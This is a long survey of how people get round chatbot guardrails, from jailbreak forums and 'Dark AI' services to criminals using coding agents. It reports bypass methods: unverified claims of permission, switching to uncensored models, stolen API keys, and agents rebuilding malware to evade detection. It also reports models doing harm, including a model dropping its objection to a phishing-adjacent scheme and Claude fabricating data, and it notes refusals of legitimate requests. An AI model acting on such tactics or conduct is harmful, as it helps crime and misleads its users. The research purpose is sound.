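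The definition also weakens the main claim of Creo's team. They measured the complexity of users' messages by vocabulary, predictability, readability and other measures, and found almost no difference between jailbreaks and ordinary chat. They infer that human jailbreakers have reached a limit and that defenders needn't expect an endless arms race. But if the sample consists largely of blunt sexual requests, their simplicity is unsurprising. Shen's long, layered prompts are better evidence of what dedicated jailbreakers write, and these grew longer over 2023. Creo's team also warn that researchers could publish more sophisticated methods for laypeople to copy.

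The rate also depends on who visits a site. OpenAI's filter flagged 6% of users' messages in Zhao's logs and 3% in a sample from *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), a collection of a million real conversations with many chatbots. It flagged 0.16% on ShareGPT, where people chose which conversations to publish. Zhao's service was free and anonymous, which probably attracted people who didn't want such chats linked to their own accounts, but its consent form would have put off anyone with a serious secret.

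In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, users got past the refusals of GPT-4 and Claude as well as less guarded models. Open models without safety training gave flagged answers more often, and some of their users had no refusal to get past, which is another reason to distrust counts that treat every offensive answer as a jailbreak.

In Zhao's logs, the share of offensive replies dropped sharply after June 2023, which the researchers attribute mainly to an OpenAI update. Creo's team found that users' own messages stayed about as offensive as before. But in Shen's tests, the shared prompts worked almost as well on GPT-3.5's June version as on the March one. Perhaps the update made the model more likely to refuse plain requests for smut but did little to stop people with good prompts, though neither team tested that explanation.

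Many requests also come from people testing or playing with a chatbot's personality. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) contains 609 test prompts built from chatbot conversations that users had posted on a Korean forum. The chatbot was a social companion, and the users tried to test it, play games with it, "tame" it or start sexual conversations. A filter for dangerous knowledge would be relevant to almost none of these conversations. The designers' main problem was deciding how the character should respond to such advances.

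Other users believe the model was wrong to refuse. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) reports a survey of 95 people, 66% of whom said that a model had refused a request they considered legitimate. Even with a random sample of that size, the true figure could be ten points higher or lower, and respondents were judging their own requests. But the survey's dual-use questions show how easily a model can refuse a legitimate request. In one, the user wants a list of common gaslighting tactics to check whether someone is manipulating them.

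### Where sharing happens now

At least two of the best-known places that Shen's team watched are gone. Jailbreak Chat stopped adding prompts in May 2023, and its owner no longer maintains it. r/ChatGPTJailbreak grew from 13,500 members to more than 229,000 before Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Users said they received no warning. Reddit's notice cited its rule against interfering with the site's normal use, and some members guessed that Reddit was protecting its data deals with AI companies.

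According to The Star's (2025) account of a WIRED investigation, Reddit users were exchanging ways to make Google's Gemini alter the clothes in photographs of women. One user posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and another replied with a fake image. Reddit removed both posts after WIRED reported them, and a spokesperson said that its rules prohibit intimate images made without consent. Most of the sexual use that researchers could see in 2023 involved a user and a text generator, whereas image tools also involved a third person who had not consented.

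X, formerly Twitter, took a similar step at almost the same time. From 15 January 2026, its terms banned jailbreaking and prompt injection aimed at overriding safety controls, and users who broke the rule could lose their accounts. The jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator drew attention to the change. PiunikaWeb reported that GitHub, the code-hosting site, was also removing collections of prompts, and it saw a coordinated effort by the big platforms. The timing is suggestive, but the platforms could have acted for different reasons, and the article gives no evidence that they had talked to one another.

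The bans mostly moved the activity elsewhere. Former Reddit users joined Discord servers, and some put their prompts on decentralised platforms, where no single company can delete them. Aliapoulios of Open Measures told IT Brew that people mainly find jailbreaks on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and that groups develop them together on Discord. X remains important despite its new terms because accounts there advertise and link to the places where people develop jailbreaks, though he said this was his own interpretation and didn't come from the data.

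Telegram, where the sellers gather, also carries the kind of image abuse that Reddit removed. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* discusses a group that tries to get around the limits on Grok, the chatbot built into X, when people were using it to turn ordinary photographs into explicit pictures of women. X promised to treat anyone who prompted Grok for illegal content as if they had uploaded it. Pixel Envy doubts the threat because X moderates its site poorly.

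In 2023, public jailbreak prompts often kept working for months. One of the five prompts with 95% success rates had been online for more than 240 days. By 2025, most shared prompts were failing from the start. *PrompTrend* (2025), which continuously collects new public jailbreaks and tests them on commercial models, reported success rates of 2.8% for prompts from Discord, 2.1% for those from Reddit and 1.3% for those from GitHub. Shen's team used different questions and older models, so the drop from its 69% doesn't measure progress, but a gap that large is unlikely to come from differences in method alone.

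Stevens's *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* describes much the same pattern among the people her security company monitors. Early jailbreaks were mostly unverified text to copy, and they often failed. Between July 2025 and July 2026, she saw users give up on fixed prompts and experiment with methods that change from one attempt to the next. How long any single prompt keeps working matters less to these users, since blocking one version hinders them little. Bitsight sells threat intelligence and benefits if the threat appears to be growing, but its finding that copied prompts often fail agrees with the *PrompTrend* results.

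In *PrompTrend*, 42.9% of the jailbreaks appeared first on Discord, whose prompts were also the most successful of the three sources. Anyone who watches only public code collections therefore sees an attack after a community has refined it. Closing a forum of 229,000 people makes it harder for a beginner to stumble on a jailbreak, but developers also lose a place to read new ones on the day they are posted.

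## Criminal forums and markets

Unlike hobbyists, who mostly give their jailbreaks away, criminals sell them, or sell access to chatbots that supposedly don't need them. The sellers' adverts and their customers' complaints are the best public record of this trade. Lin, Cui and colleagues (2024) published the first large survey of it, *Malla*. Between November 2022 and October 2023, they used 145 search terms related to language models to collect 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums. They sorted the listings with GPT-4 and then by hand, and found only 25 that advertised a malicious AI service, covering 14 services in total.

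The researchers' total of 212 is much larger because it includes 198 chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where anyone can customise a chatbot and share it. They searched both sites for chatbots with suspicious descriptions, then asked each one for malware, phishing emails and scam websites. They counted a chatbot if it gave at least one usable answer in three tries. Those on FlowGPT had been used about 10,600 times each on average, compared with 3,800 for a sample of the site's popular ordinary chatbots. The 14 paid services are a better measure of the criminal trade, because the people using the free sites' chatbots could have been fraudsters or just curious, and some of the makers were probably hobbyists.

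### What a Dark AI service sold

Dark AI services are chatbots sold to criminals as free of restrictions. The best known, WormGPT, went on sale in July 2023 for €109 a month and was advertised as a tool for producing malware, phishing emails and scam sites. Listings for such services rose from 2 to 12 in July and August that year.

Lin's team found that every service they could examine ran on an existing model, although names like WormGPT suggest that criminals had built their own AI. They read the source code where they had it, watched the traffic between a service and its supplier, and trained a classifier to recognise each model from its answers. Across all 212 chatbots they identified eight models. Four came from OpenAI, two came from Anthropic, and two were open-weight models that didn't refuse harmful requests.

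| Service | Advertised price | What it ran on | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | €109 a month | GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model, by its sellers' account | Researchers paid and never got access |
| FraudGPT | €90 a month | Unknown | Researchers paid and never got access |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak | Website shut down by March 2024 |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak | Still available in March 2024 |
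| Evil-GPT | $10 | An older OpenAI model that refused little | Stopped when OpenAI retired the model |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | An uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2 | Still available in March 2024 |

A seller needed only a jailbreak or an uncensored model, and a website to put in front of it. EscapeGPT's traffic showed that it used GPT-3.5, with a setting that labelled the jailbreak "gpt-evil". Depending on someone else's model also made the business fragile. When OpenAI retired two of its older models on 4 January 2024, apparently as routine housekeeping, three of the nine services the researchers had obtained stopped working.

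Some sellers had no product at all. Lin's team also paid for BLACKHATGPT, the most expensive service at $199 a month, and received nothing. DarkBERT's seller became suspicious when the team asked what it could do, and refused to sell it. Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, tried to buy FraudGPT. After long negotiations on Telegram, the seller supplied a username and password that didn't work, then asked for cryptocurrency to buy software that would break through FraudGPT's login page. Several other buyers told Talos that the same seller had cheated them.

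Fraud of this kind is normal in criminal markets, where a cheated customer can't go to the police. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) studied people on the forum exploit.in who sell crypters, tools that disguise malware from antivirus software. It found that a significant fraction of them failed to deliver, refused to let buyers test the product, or faked their reviews. One genuine low-cost crypter service charged $109 a month for unlimited use, close to WormGPT's price. Criminals were therefore already used to paying similar prices to get past a defence, and to being cheated by sellers.

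WormGPT earned little for a product with so much press coverage. Lin's team traced two cryptocurrency addresses that received $28,325 in 84 payments between July and September 2023. Almost all of the money came from 27 Bitcoin payments averaging nearly $1,000 each. Even if nobody paid twice, those addresses probably served fewer than a hundred customers. At least one group of customers, the researchers, paid and received nothing. WormGPT's sellers soon announced they were closing it because of media pressure.

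The services that did work were mediocre. The researchers tested nine of them with requests taken mostly from the sellers' adverts. Malicious code from the two best compiled about two-thirds of the time, compared with 5% for XXXGPT. When the researchers asked for attacks on two known flaws in a call-centre program, the services produced 50 attempts, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Sixteen of the 22 only printed a description of the flaw or downloaded a web page about it. Some of the services' code did work on a training site with deliberately weak security.

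The services' phishing emails were also unimpressive. In a test, 83 participants recognised 78% of them, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. The participants were generally suspicious, and also mistook 39% of genuine emails for phishing. BadGPT, which cost $120 a month, did worse than Evil-GPT, which cost $10. These results describe models from 2023, and a seller who could get one of today's models past its guardrails would have a much better product.

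### What forum members did with AI

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) looked at what forum members said about using what was advertised. They searched CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, for threads that mentioned AI. They found 97,895 that had started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of these threads by hand and sorted them by theme, and one of them also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

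The paper's title refers to two possible futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", a term from the anime series *Ghost in the Shell*, AI agents run whole criminal businesses, so one person can buy the capabilities of a gang. In "vibercrime", people use AI to write code they don't fully understand, which brings in more beginners but changes the business little. The researchers found small signs of both and no sign that AI had transformed the forums' economy.

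A language model picked 2,603 of the study's 3,203 threads after the researchers asked it to look for talk of AI coding, and about a fifth of its choices were irrelevant. The researchers picked the other 600 at random, half of them spread across automatically generated topics, and found more common uses of AI that the model's selection had missed. Because the threads were chosen this way, the study can't give the percentage of criminals who use AI for a given purpose, and it relies mainly on what two people did not find after extensive reading.

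#### Dark AI and jailbreaks

Dark AI attracted far more interest than use. Forum members asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking, and pasted in conversations in which a chatbot discussed crime in very general terms. Most of those who tried to get working code reported that they couldn't without expert knowledge of their own. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners used these services to learn hacking or build working tools. When they left the market, the apparent developers of one well-known service admitted that they had sold an unrestricted ChatGPT and that anyone could get the same or better results with a well-known jailbreak.

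The researchers compare the excitement about WormGPT to other rituals of would-be hackers, such as buying trivial hacking tools and installing specialist software for show. If they are right, many of the people who discussed it on criminal forums had more in common with hobbyists than with working criminals, and counting their posts would exaggerate the threat.

Talk of Dark AI declined from early 2024, and forum members turned mainly to jailbreaking the mainstream chatbots. From late 2024 they complained that jailbreaks had become hard to find and usually lasted only a few days to a week. Many said that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had lighter guardrails than the American ones. Others shared established jailbreaks for open-weight models, which no company can patch. Those models were slower, needed expensive hardware and gave worse answers, although by late 2026 the best of them trailed the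 closed models by only months.

#### Beginners, coders and spammers

Beginners gained little from AI, with or without guardrails. To get a useful program from a chatbot, they had to know what to ask for and notice when the result was wrong. One forum member warned that people without basic coding knowledge wouldn't know which part had broken, so they couldn't ask the chatbot to fix it. When another posted a method for hiding malware, developed with DeepSeek's help, a more experienced user replied that a security analyst would celebrate if this was the next generation of attacks.

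Forum members also needed AI less than outsiders tend to assume. Most low-level cybercrime uses ready-made scripts, which newcomers can copy without writing any code. People sell these scripts, then give them away once they have lost some of their value. Newcomers also come to forums for company and a shared identity, which a chatbot can't offer, and several members complained about AI-written posts for this reason.

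Members who could already program found AI useful for ordinary coding, much of it for legitimate jobs or hobbies. One had spent an hour trying ten scripts for downloading his email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. A harmless request like his doesn't need a jailbreak. Some members worried that they were losing their skills, and others argued that only a real hacker could use AI properly. Hughes and colleagues warn that people judge their own productivity badly, so these reports of saved time may be exaggerated.

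AI made the most difference in fraud, spam and other schemes that were already automated and earned very little per attempt. Forum members used it to fill websites with articles that earned advertising money, write e-books, run social media bots, and chat with the targets of romance scams. Even successful schemes often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week, and most still took hours of editing and account management. AI also hurt these businesses. Google's AI summaries took visitors away from spam sites, whose owners responded by producing more pages. Some romance scammers complained that lonely people were now talking to chatbots instead of to them.

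Most of spammers' requests get through guardrails because they look like anyone else's. Most of the measures that hindered spammers, such as Google's rankings and social networks' bot detection, came from the platforms where they posted.

### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues extended their collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read another 575. The collection grew by more than 77,000 threads in seven months, about four times the earlier monthly rate. A thread counts if anyone in it mentions AI, so this growth doesn't mean that criminal use quadrupled.

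The biggest change was the mass adoption of Claude for coding, which happened on the forums at about the same time as in ordinary software companies. Members overwhelmingly used it for the general programming that an illegal business needs, such as building a website. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and people who had finished AI-written projects complained that nobody would buy them. The tool gave no one an advantage because everyone had it, and many members reported falling prices for software work. Some were supplementing their fraud income with low-paid manual jobs.

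Jailbreaking remained a major concern, but the methods had become more elaborate. One method from spring 2026 needed several pieces of software working together. The researchers take this as a sign that the companies' countermeasures were fairly successful. It also shows that some forum members had the skill and patience to continue.

Forum members had begun to offer new services around mainstream AI products. They removed the watermarks that AI companies add to generated images, and sold "skills", or packaged instructions for AI agents. They also talked much more about phone farms, large collections of mobile phones that make one operator look like many customers. AI agents mostly did tedious administrative work. The researchers had already found no market for agents that could run botnets or launder money. They acknowledge that established groups may have built their own, but they would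 have expected to see guides and sellers by then.

### Uncensored models at home, mainstream models in conversation

Zilong Lin, who led the survey of the 2023 market, later studied models that people can use instead of buying from a Dark AI seller. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 17,104 models on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing open-weight models, and classed 11,598 as uncensored. Installing and testing them all would have taken too long, so the researchers inferred which were uncensored from the models and training data each one came from. They then tested 84 of the 11,598 at random, and all were uncensored.

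About three-quarters of the 11,598 models are compressed copies that run on smaller computers, so only about 3,000 are distinct. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has more than 19 million downloads. It is a general-purpose model whose makers never gave it guardrails, and many of the people who downloaded it surely had no interest in forbidden material. Among models whose developers described a purpose, the researchers found 3,446 for explicit role-play and 413 for offensive cybersecurity.

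They also searched three criminal forums, collected 16,106 listings and found 32 that concerned these models. Twenty promoted an application, such as WormGPT. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to run a free equivalent at home. One thread was titled "Forget W0rmGPT, Try this Instead". This advice undercut the Dark AI sellers, because people with enough technical skill to make much use of the product could follow the advice instead of paying €109 a month.

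In *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues counted mentions of AI on Dread, a large dark-web forum similar to Reddit. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud-related communities, written between February 2018 and January 2026. Only 1,102 of them, or 0.3%, mentioned AI. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude accounted for 968 matches, and models built for crime, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, for 109.

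This nine-to-one ratio needs adjustment. The researchers searched for only five criminal models by name, all well known by 2023, so they would have missed newer ones. Their general-purpose category also included the abbreviation "LLM", which accounted for 219 matches and isn't specific to mainstream models. Without it, mainstream models still lead by about seven to one. A mention isn't evidence of use, and some people who named WormGPT may have been warning others that it was a scam. But the count agrees with what Hughes's team read on other forums, where members mainly discussed ordinary products.

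Sundriyal's team also divided the nine communities by stage of fraud, from acquiring tools to laundering the money. The hacking community produced 62% of all mentions of AI, while the communities that discussed attacking banks and laundering the proceeds produced eight mentions in total. Fraudsters may make little use of AI when they handle money, or they may not discuss that part of their work where strangers can read it. The researchers say they can't tell from their data.

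### Selling sexual images

The trade in AI tools without guardrails looks much stronger in sexual imagery, where buyers can see at once whether they got what they paid for, than in hacking. In spring 2023 a forum member said he and three partners had built an AI that could make any woman appear nude. He charged $1 for one picture, $8 for ten and $75 for ninety.

By 2025, "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, had become a routine online business. For *It Takes a Forum* (2026), Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues studied 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities between June and November 2025, along with 282,154 comments from a long-running 4chan discussion. On Reddit they identified 54 commercial nudification apps and 3,683 posts or comments that mentioned one. Promoters often advertised the apps, some with links that earned them a reward for each new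 customer.

On 4chan, three-quarters of requests for tools or guidance were for ways to make the images independently, mostly with open-weight image models and add-on files that teach a model what a particular person looks like. People who run these models themselves have no company's guardrails to get past. Yet Grok accounted for 12.9% of model mentions, slightly more than the open-weight Stable Diffusion. Some users evidently found it easier to get round a company's restrictions, or to use a product with weak ones, than to set up their own software.

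Making the images yourself takes effort. Of 17,702 requests for someone else to make an image, the researchers could match only 62 with a reply that supplied one. Their automatic classifier tended to miss cases, so the true figure is probably higher, but most people who asked evidently did not get an image. They could instead pay for an app or learn to make the images themselves. Of 71 named users who began posting images during the study, 40 had first been in contact with someone who taught others.

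In May 2025 Civitai, a major site for sharing image models, removed models that imitated real people. Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions of tools and files on 4chan rose briefly in July and August, and they suggest that some of the sharing had moved there. Their data begin in June, so the researchers can't tell how much sharing went on before the ban.

Paid sexual chat services use both guarded and unguarded models. Lin's study found 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models, of which 37 offered explicit role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malware. One of the role-play sites, Muah.AI, had over 14,000 active users and charged $19.99 to $99.99 a month. Every plan included uncensored models, and the more expensive plans added more capable mainstream models such as GPT-4. The site renamed its uncensored models, which hid their origin. It has begun removing prompts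 that describe child sexual abuse, though some users have rewritten theirs to evade its rules.

### Selling accounts

Criminals also buy and sell accounts with the mainstream AI companies. Hughes and colleagues saw forum members trading OpenAI credit within months of ChatGPT's release, and later a lively market in accounts on the main chatbots. Some customers wanted to get round a ban, as earlier forum users had with social media. Many had reached their usage limit and wanted a premium account at a discount. Sellers may have stolen some of these accounts and may be sharing others among several buyers, but adverts don't reliably show which.

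A resold account bypasses only the guardrails that depend on who the customer is, such as bans and account checks. The model still refuses harmful requests, and classifiers still scan every message. The trade probably does the most damage to later review, because the requests of strangers who share an account are mixed together, and a banned buyer only has to buy another login.

Other buyers are students and researchers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to leading models for use in other software. AI companies restrict access in some countries, and many academics can't afford the official prices, so they turn to resellers. These resellers often violate local rules as well as the companies' terms, which forbid resale, and they don't always provide the model they advertise. A company that detects resold access has found someone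 who broke its terms but may not be a criminal.

In 2026, Hughes's team noticed a marked rise in people on the resale market selling fake access to Claude and fake upgrades to its top subscription. Scammers in 2023 had used the names of supposed criminal AIs such as WormGPT as bait, but these sellers used the name of a mainstream product, presumably because that was what their customers wanted.

### Do guardrails add enough friction?

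Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails have made criminal use of AI harder to expand, even though people can often get past them. They argue that petty cybercrime earns so little from each victim that it is profitable only when the operator can repeat it cheaply thousands of times. A determined individual can still use a jailbreak that fails within days, but a seller building a business on it wouldn't have time to attract customers, automate the work and recover the cost. The researchers compare this to the repeated closure of illegal websites, which raises the cost of staying in business even though each closure looks futile by itself.

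The authors' conclusion is more credible because they are severe critics of the AI industry and admit that it is perhaps counter-intuitive for a critical paper. It also fits the *PrompTrend* finding that nearly all publicly shared jailbreaks were failing by 2025. In early 2026, Grok let ordinary users make sexual images of real people with very little effort, and abuse spread on a scale that paid services and home-made tools had not reached. Hughes's team contrast this with the earlier trade, when making such images took skill or money.

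The case that guardrails made the difference is weaker for hacking. Beginners got little help from unrestricted models either. The researchers think this is because beginners lacked basic knowledge and could already copy ready-made scripts. If so, beginners may not have done much more hacking even without guardrails. But the unrestricted models they tried were much less capable than the guarded ones, so the beginners' failure doesn't show what they could do with a strong model that never refused. That comparison will become easier to make as open-weight models improve.

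The complaints about short-lived jailbreaks also come from people who didn't have a reliable one. Anyone who does has good reason to keep it private, as some Discord users tried to do in 2023. The forums show how long public jailbreaks last, but private ones may last much longer.

The largest gap in the evidence is how little of it comes from skilled criminals. The study covers only forums that anyone can join, so it leaves out invitation-only groups, organised gangs and state-backed hackers, and it may miss some ordinary trade that has moved to Telegram or Discord. The researchers suspect that more professional operations carry out AI fraud with cloned voices or faked video, because forum members mostly discussed it as something they had read about in the news. They argue that a really useful technique would still eventually produce adverts, tutorials and boasting, because criminals sell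 to one another. This is persuasive for petty crime, where people make money by selling tools, but much less so for a gang that earns more by keeping its methods to itself. When Talos researchers later read attackers' own chat logs, they came to the opposite view of guardrails.

Hughes and colleagues suggest measuring the friction guardrails create by tracking the price of forbidden images. If guardrails make these images hard to produce, people will pay someone else to produce them, and the price should rise and fall with the strength of the guardrails. Researchers could collect these prices over the years without testing jailbreaks or relying on a company's own figures.

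For hacking services, prices would probably be a poor measure of how well guardrails work. In the 2023 market, BadGPT cost twelve times as much as Evil-GPT and performed worse, and several of the most expensive services didn't exist. When buyers can't judge a product before paying, its price mostly reflects what the seller thinks they will believe. Image prices would be a better measure, but they would also fall if more sellers entered the market, computing became cheaper, or open-weight image models became easier to use, even if guardrails stayed the same. To isolate the effect of guardrails, a researcher would have to compare prices for pictures made with a guarded model and with an open one over the same period. So far, Hughes's team has published one seller's price list, from spring 2023.

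## Attackers' chat logs and company incident reports

Criminals discuss AI on forums, but their conversations with the AI itself are usually private. However, coding assistants such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex keep records of those conversations on the user's machine. In August 2026 Cisco Talos published a study of records that attackers had left behind. Nick Biasini of Talos said the attackers had exposed the files online through mistakes in their own security, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. The researchers could therefore read conversations that the attackers had thought were private.

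Talos describes its collection as significant but doesn't count the people, sessions or refusals in it. Talos found three kinds of activity. Some people used AI to write malicious software, and others used it to run existing criminal operations on a larger scale. Many were looking for security flaws, often for bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report weaknesses.

### Three people and their coding assistants

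An operator with little grasp of programming asked for a tool to carry out denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. The operator claimed to be testing the defences of a home network, and the model asked some questions about the target, then built a basic tool. The operator then complained that bots weren't connecting properly. The bots were Android televisions, and the operator seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them. As the requests continued, the model objected increasingly strongly, while the operator insisted that the devices were only simulations. The operator could no longer repair or improve the tool without first arguing with the model. Talos thought the operator might start earning money from attacks if the model kept cooperating.

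The operator in the second case already knew the bulk email business well. They owned the domain of Tubely, a social site from around 2010, and had tens of millions of addresses, including 20 million records of another company's shoppers. They planned to send each address a harmless-looking notice about a privacy policy and keep the addresses of people who accepted it for later campaigns. They left nearly all the engineering to the model, sometimes with instructions as short as "u do it".

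The operator asked whether this was legal. The model replied that the recipients had never signed up to Tubely and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the operator claimed that Tubely had once had about 50 million users, the model dropped its objection and offered its own innocent explanation for the names of the other companies' datasets. Talos found old complaints that Tubely had collected people's email passwords and invited everyone in their address books.

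The resulting system worked badly. Its messages failed a standard authentication check throughout the period Talos could see, and Gmail began limiting them. Much of the model's work was fixing faults that its own earlier changes had caused. Talos still concluded that AI had greatly extended what a skilled mailer who was a weak programmer could do.

The third person appeared to be a legitimate researcher working through Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties. The researcher's instructions to the model listed the systems the client had authorised for testing, those that were off limits, and payments of $100 to $1,600 per flaw. The model helped without difficulty and produced more than 40 findings, each with evidence and a draft report. Guardrails that blocked this work would have hurt both the researcher and the client.

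### What the models refused

Talos found no elaborate jailbreaks in the logs, and an unverified claim of permission was usually enough to get a model's help. "I was hoping there would be a little bit more protection," Biasini told Axios, though he acknowledged that the models also have to serve professional security testers.

The models refused some requests. A Portuguese-speaking operator, whose 64 sessions mixed what looked like real consultancy with more doubtful work, asked for an attack on a live website, and the model refused to help without written authorisation. It also declined to build a fake human-resources form for stealing passwords. In other sessions, however, the same operator got help with password guessing, and the logs show about 1.9 million attempts, none successful. Several apparent beginners who wanted to earn bounties were also asked for proof of authorisation. One was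 told that testing a company's systems without permission "is unauthorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act", an American law.

Attackers sometimes continued after a model refused. A Spanish-speaking operator was looking for flaws in small apps that run inside the Telegram messaging service, some of which hold cryptocurrency. When the first model refused, the operator switched to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the operator's AI agent copied a database of more than 1,300 users and prepared to withdraw money. Forum members studied by Hughes and colleagues had complained that uncensored models were slow and gave worse answers, but this one was good enough to break into poorly secured apps.

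Talos and Hughes's team agree that what attackers get from AI depends on their skill. A French-speaking hacker who was better at running attacks than at programming used AI to turn public research on a software flaw into a system for stealing passwords and keys. The system had a list of 9,180 targets and collected data from 54. A Chinese-speaking operator's model took more than 4,200 actions over two long sessions. It found a way to watch recordings from other people's surveillance cameras, but its attempt to take over a server failed. Unskilled users mostly ended up with tools they couldn't maintain.

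### Extortion and espionage with a coding agent

AI companies receive attackers' prompts along with details of the accounts that sent them, but they publish only a few cases at a time. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025), from Anthropic's threat intelligence team, describes an unusually aggressive case in which a criminal used Claude Code to extort money from healthcare, government and religious organisations. Particle.news' *Anthropic Reports Real-World Criminal Use of Claude, Tightens Safeguards* reports 17 targets in one month, with the largest demands exceeding $500,000.

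Claude helped at nearly every stage of the attacks, from finding targets to collecting passwords and breaking into networks. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025), it also chose which data to steal, read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and produced the ransom notes shown on their screens. Anthropic tightened its safeguards in response. The same Anthropic report described a criminal with only basic coding skills who used AI to produce ransomware and sold it. This is a rare counterexample to the forum evidence that beginners gained little.

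In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against about 30 organisations, which its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) presents as a turning point. The hackers had told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were testing defences. Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' summary, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. Only some of the intrusions succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the organisations and added new classifiers. It was also developing ways to detect such attacks earlier, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First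 Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*.

### Doubts about autonomy

Outside researchers questioned the 80% to 90% figure almost immediately. Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs confirming the campaign, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported that experts also disagreed about how much of the operation was autonomous.

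Anthropic's own account gives some reasons for caution about its claim that an AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous. Briefly's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* quotes the company saying that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", so people had to check its results. Humans also made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign, according to the company's statement in technology24foryou's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). Measuring automation as a percentage of the work gives a thousand routine scans more weight than the choice of target, so an attack can be 90% automated and still depend on a few people's decisions.

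Talos later published the kind of evidence Tentler had asked for, though from different attackers. In its logs, operators typed a goal and left the model to run hundreds or thousands of commands. This makes Anthropic's description of the method more believable, but it doesn't confirm the percentage. The failures in the same logs also suggest that the number of commands run is a poor measure of success.

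Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and finds the same working method among spies, thieves and political activists:

- Russian-speaking hackers, whose activity matched public reports on the state-linked group Midnight Blizzard, went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software recognised their malware, AI agents altered and rebuilt it until the software no longer did.
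- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment not to release it, broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all of the work.
- A French-speaking activist working alone targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and got inside at least 14. The activist built a search engine where anyone could look up supporters of a political movement by name.

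Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to these groups, warned authorities and partner companies, and adjusted its monitoring. It cautions that humans still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. It also notes that a more automated attack isn't necessarily more harmful, since a human directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

Google has found automated attacks partly by examining attackers' own servers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, describes an exposed server running a system called exploit_agent. Whenever the makers of popular web software released a security fix, the system worked out what the fix had repaired, then wrote and launched an attack on sites that hadn't yet installed it. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026)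 reports that this was the first time Google's analysts had seen attackers automate both the writing and the launching without human involvement. The operator seemed mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. A note in the settings called the project a "pilot".

Google distinguishes these intrusions from attacks that are autonomous at every stage, according to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers still mostly exploit known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and more widely. For example, ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a criminal who, in less than six hours, planned, built and ran a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials.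 Google responds to such cases by disabling accounts, strengthening Gemini's safeguards and sharing what it learns with defenders.

On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that since at least August attackers had been using ARTEX, a free AI tool for simulated attacks, against real organisations in finance, healthcare, defence and other sectors. The security company Acronis traced activity in Taiwan, Thailand and Mexico to one operator who had connected more than ten AI models to hacking tools, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026).

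Many of these attackers don't have an account that a company could trace to them. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI account. A company can't ban the thief without also cutting off the customer who owns the key. According to Help Net Security, victims' bills in some cases Google investigated passed $100,000 in a day, and thieves resold access through underground shops. A Russian-speaking criminal used stolen keys while attacking about 30 AI companies in four days, trying and failing to reach an unreleased Claude model.

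### Fraud and influence operations

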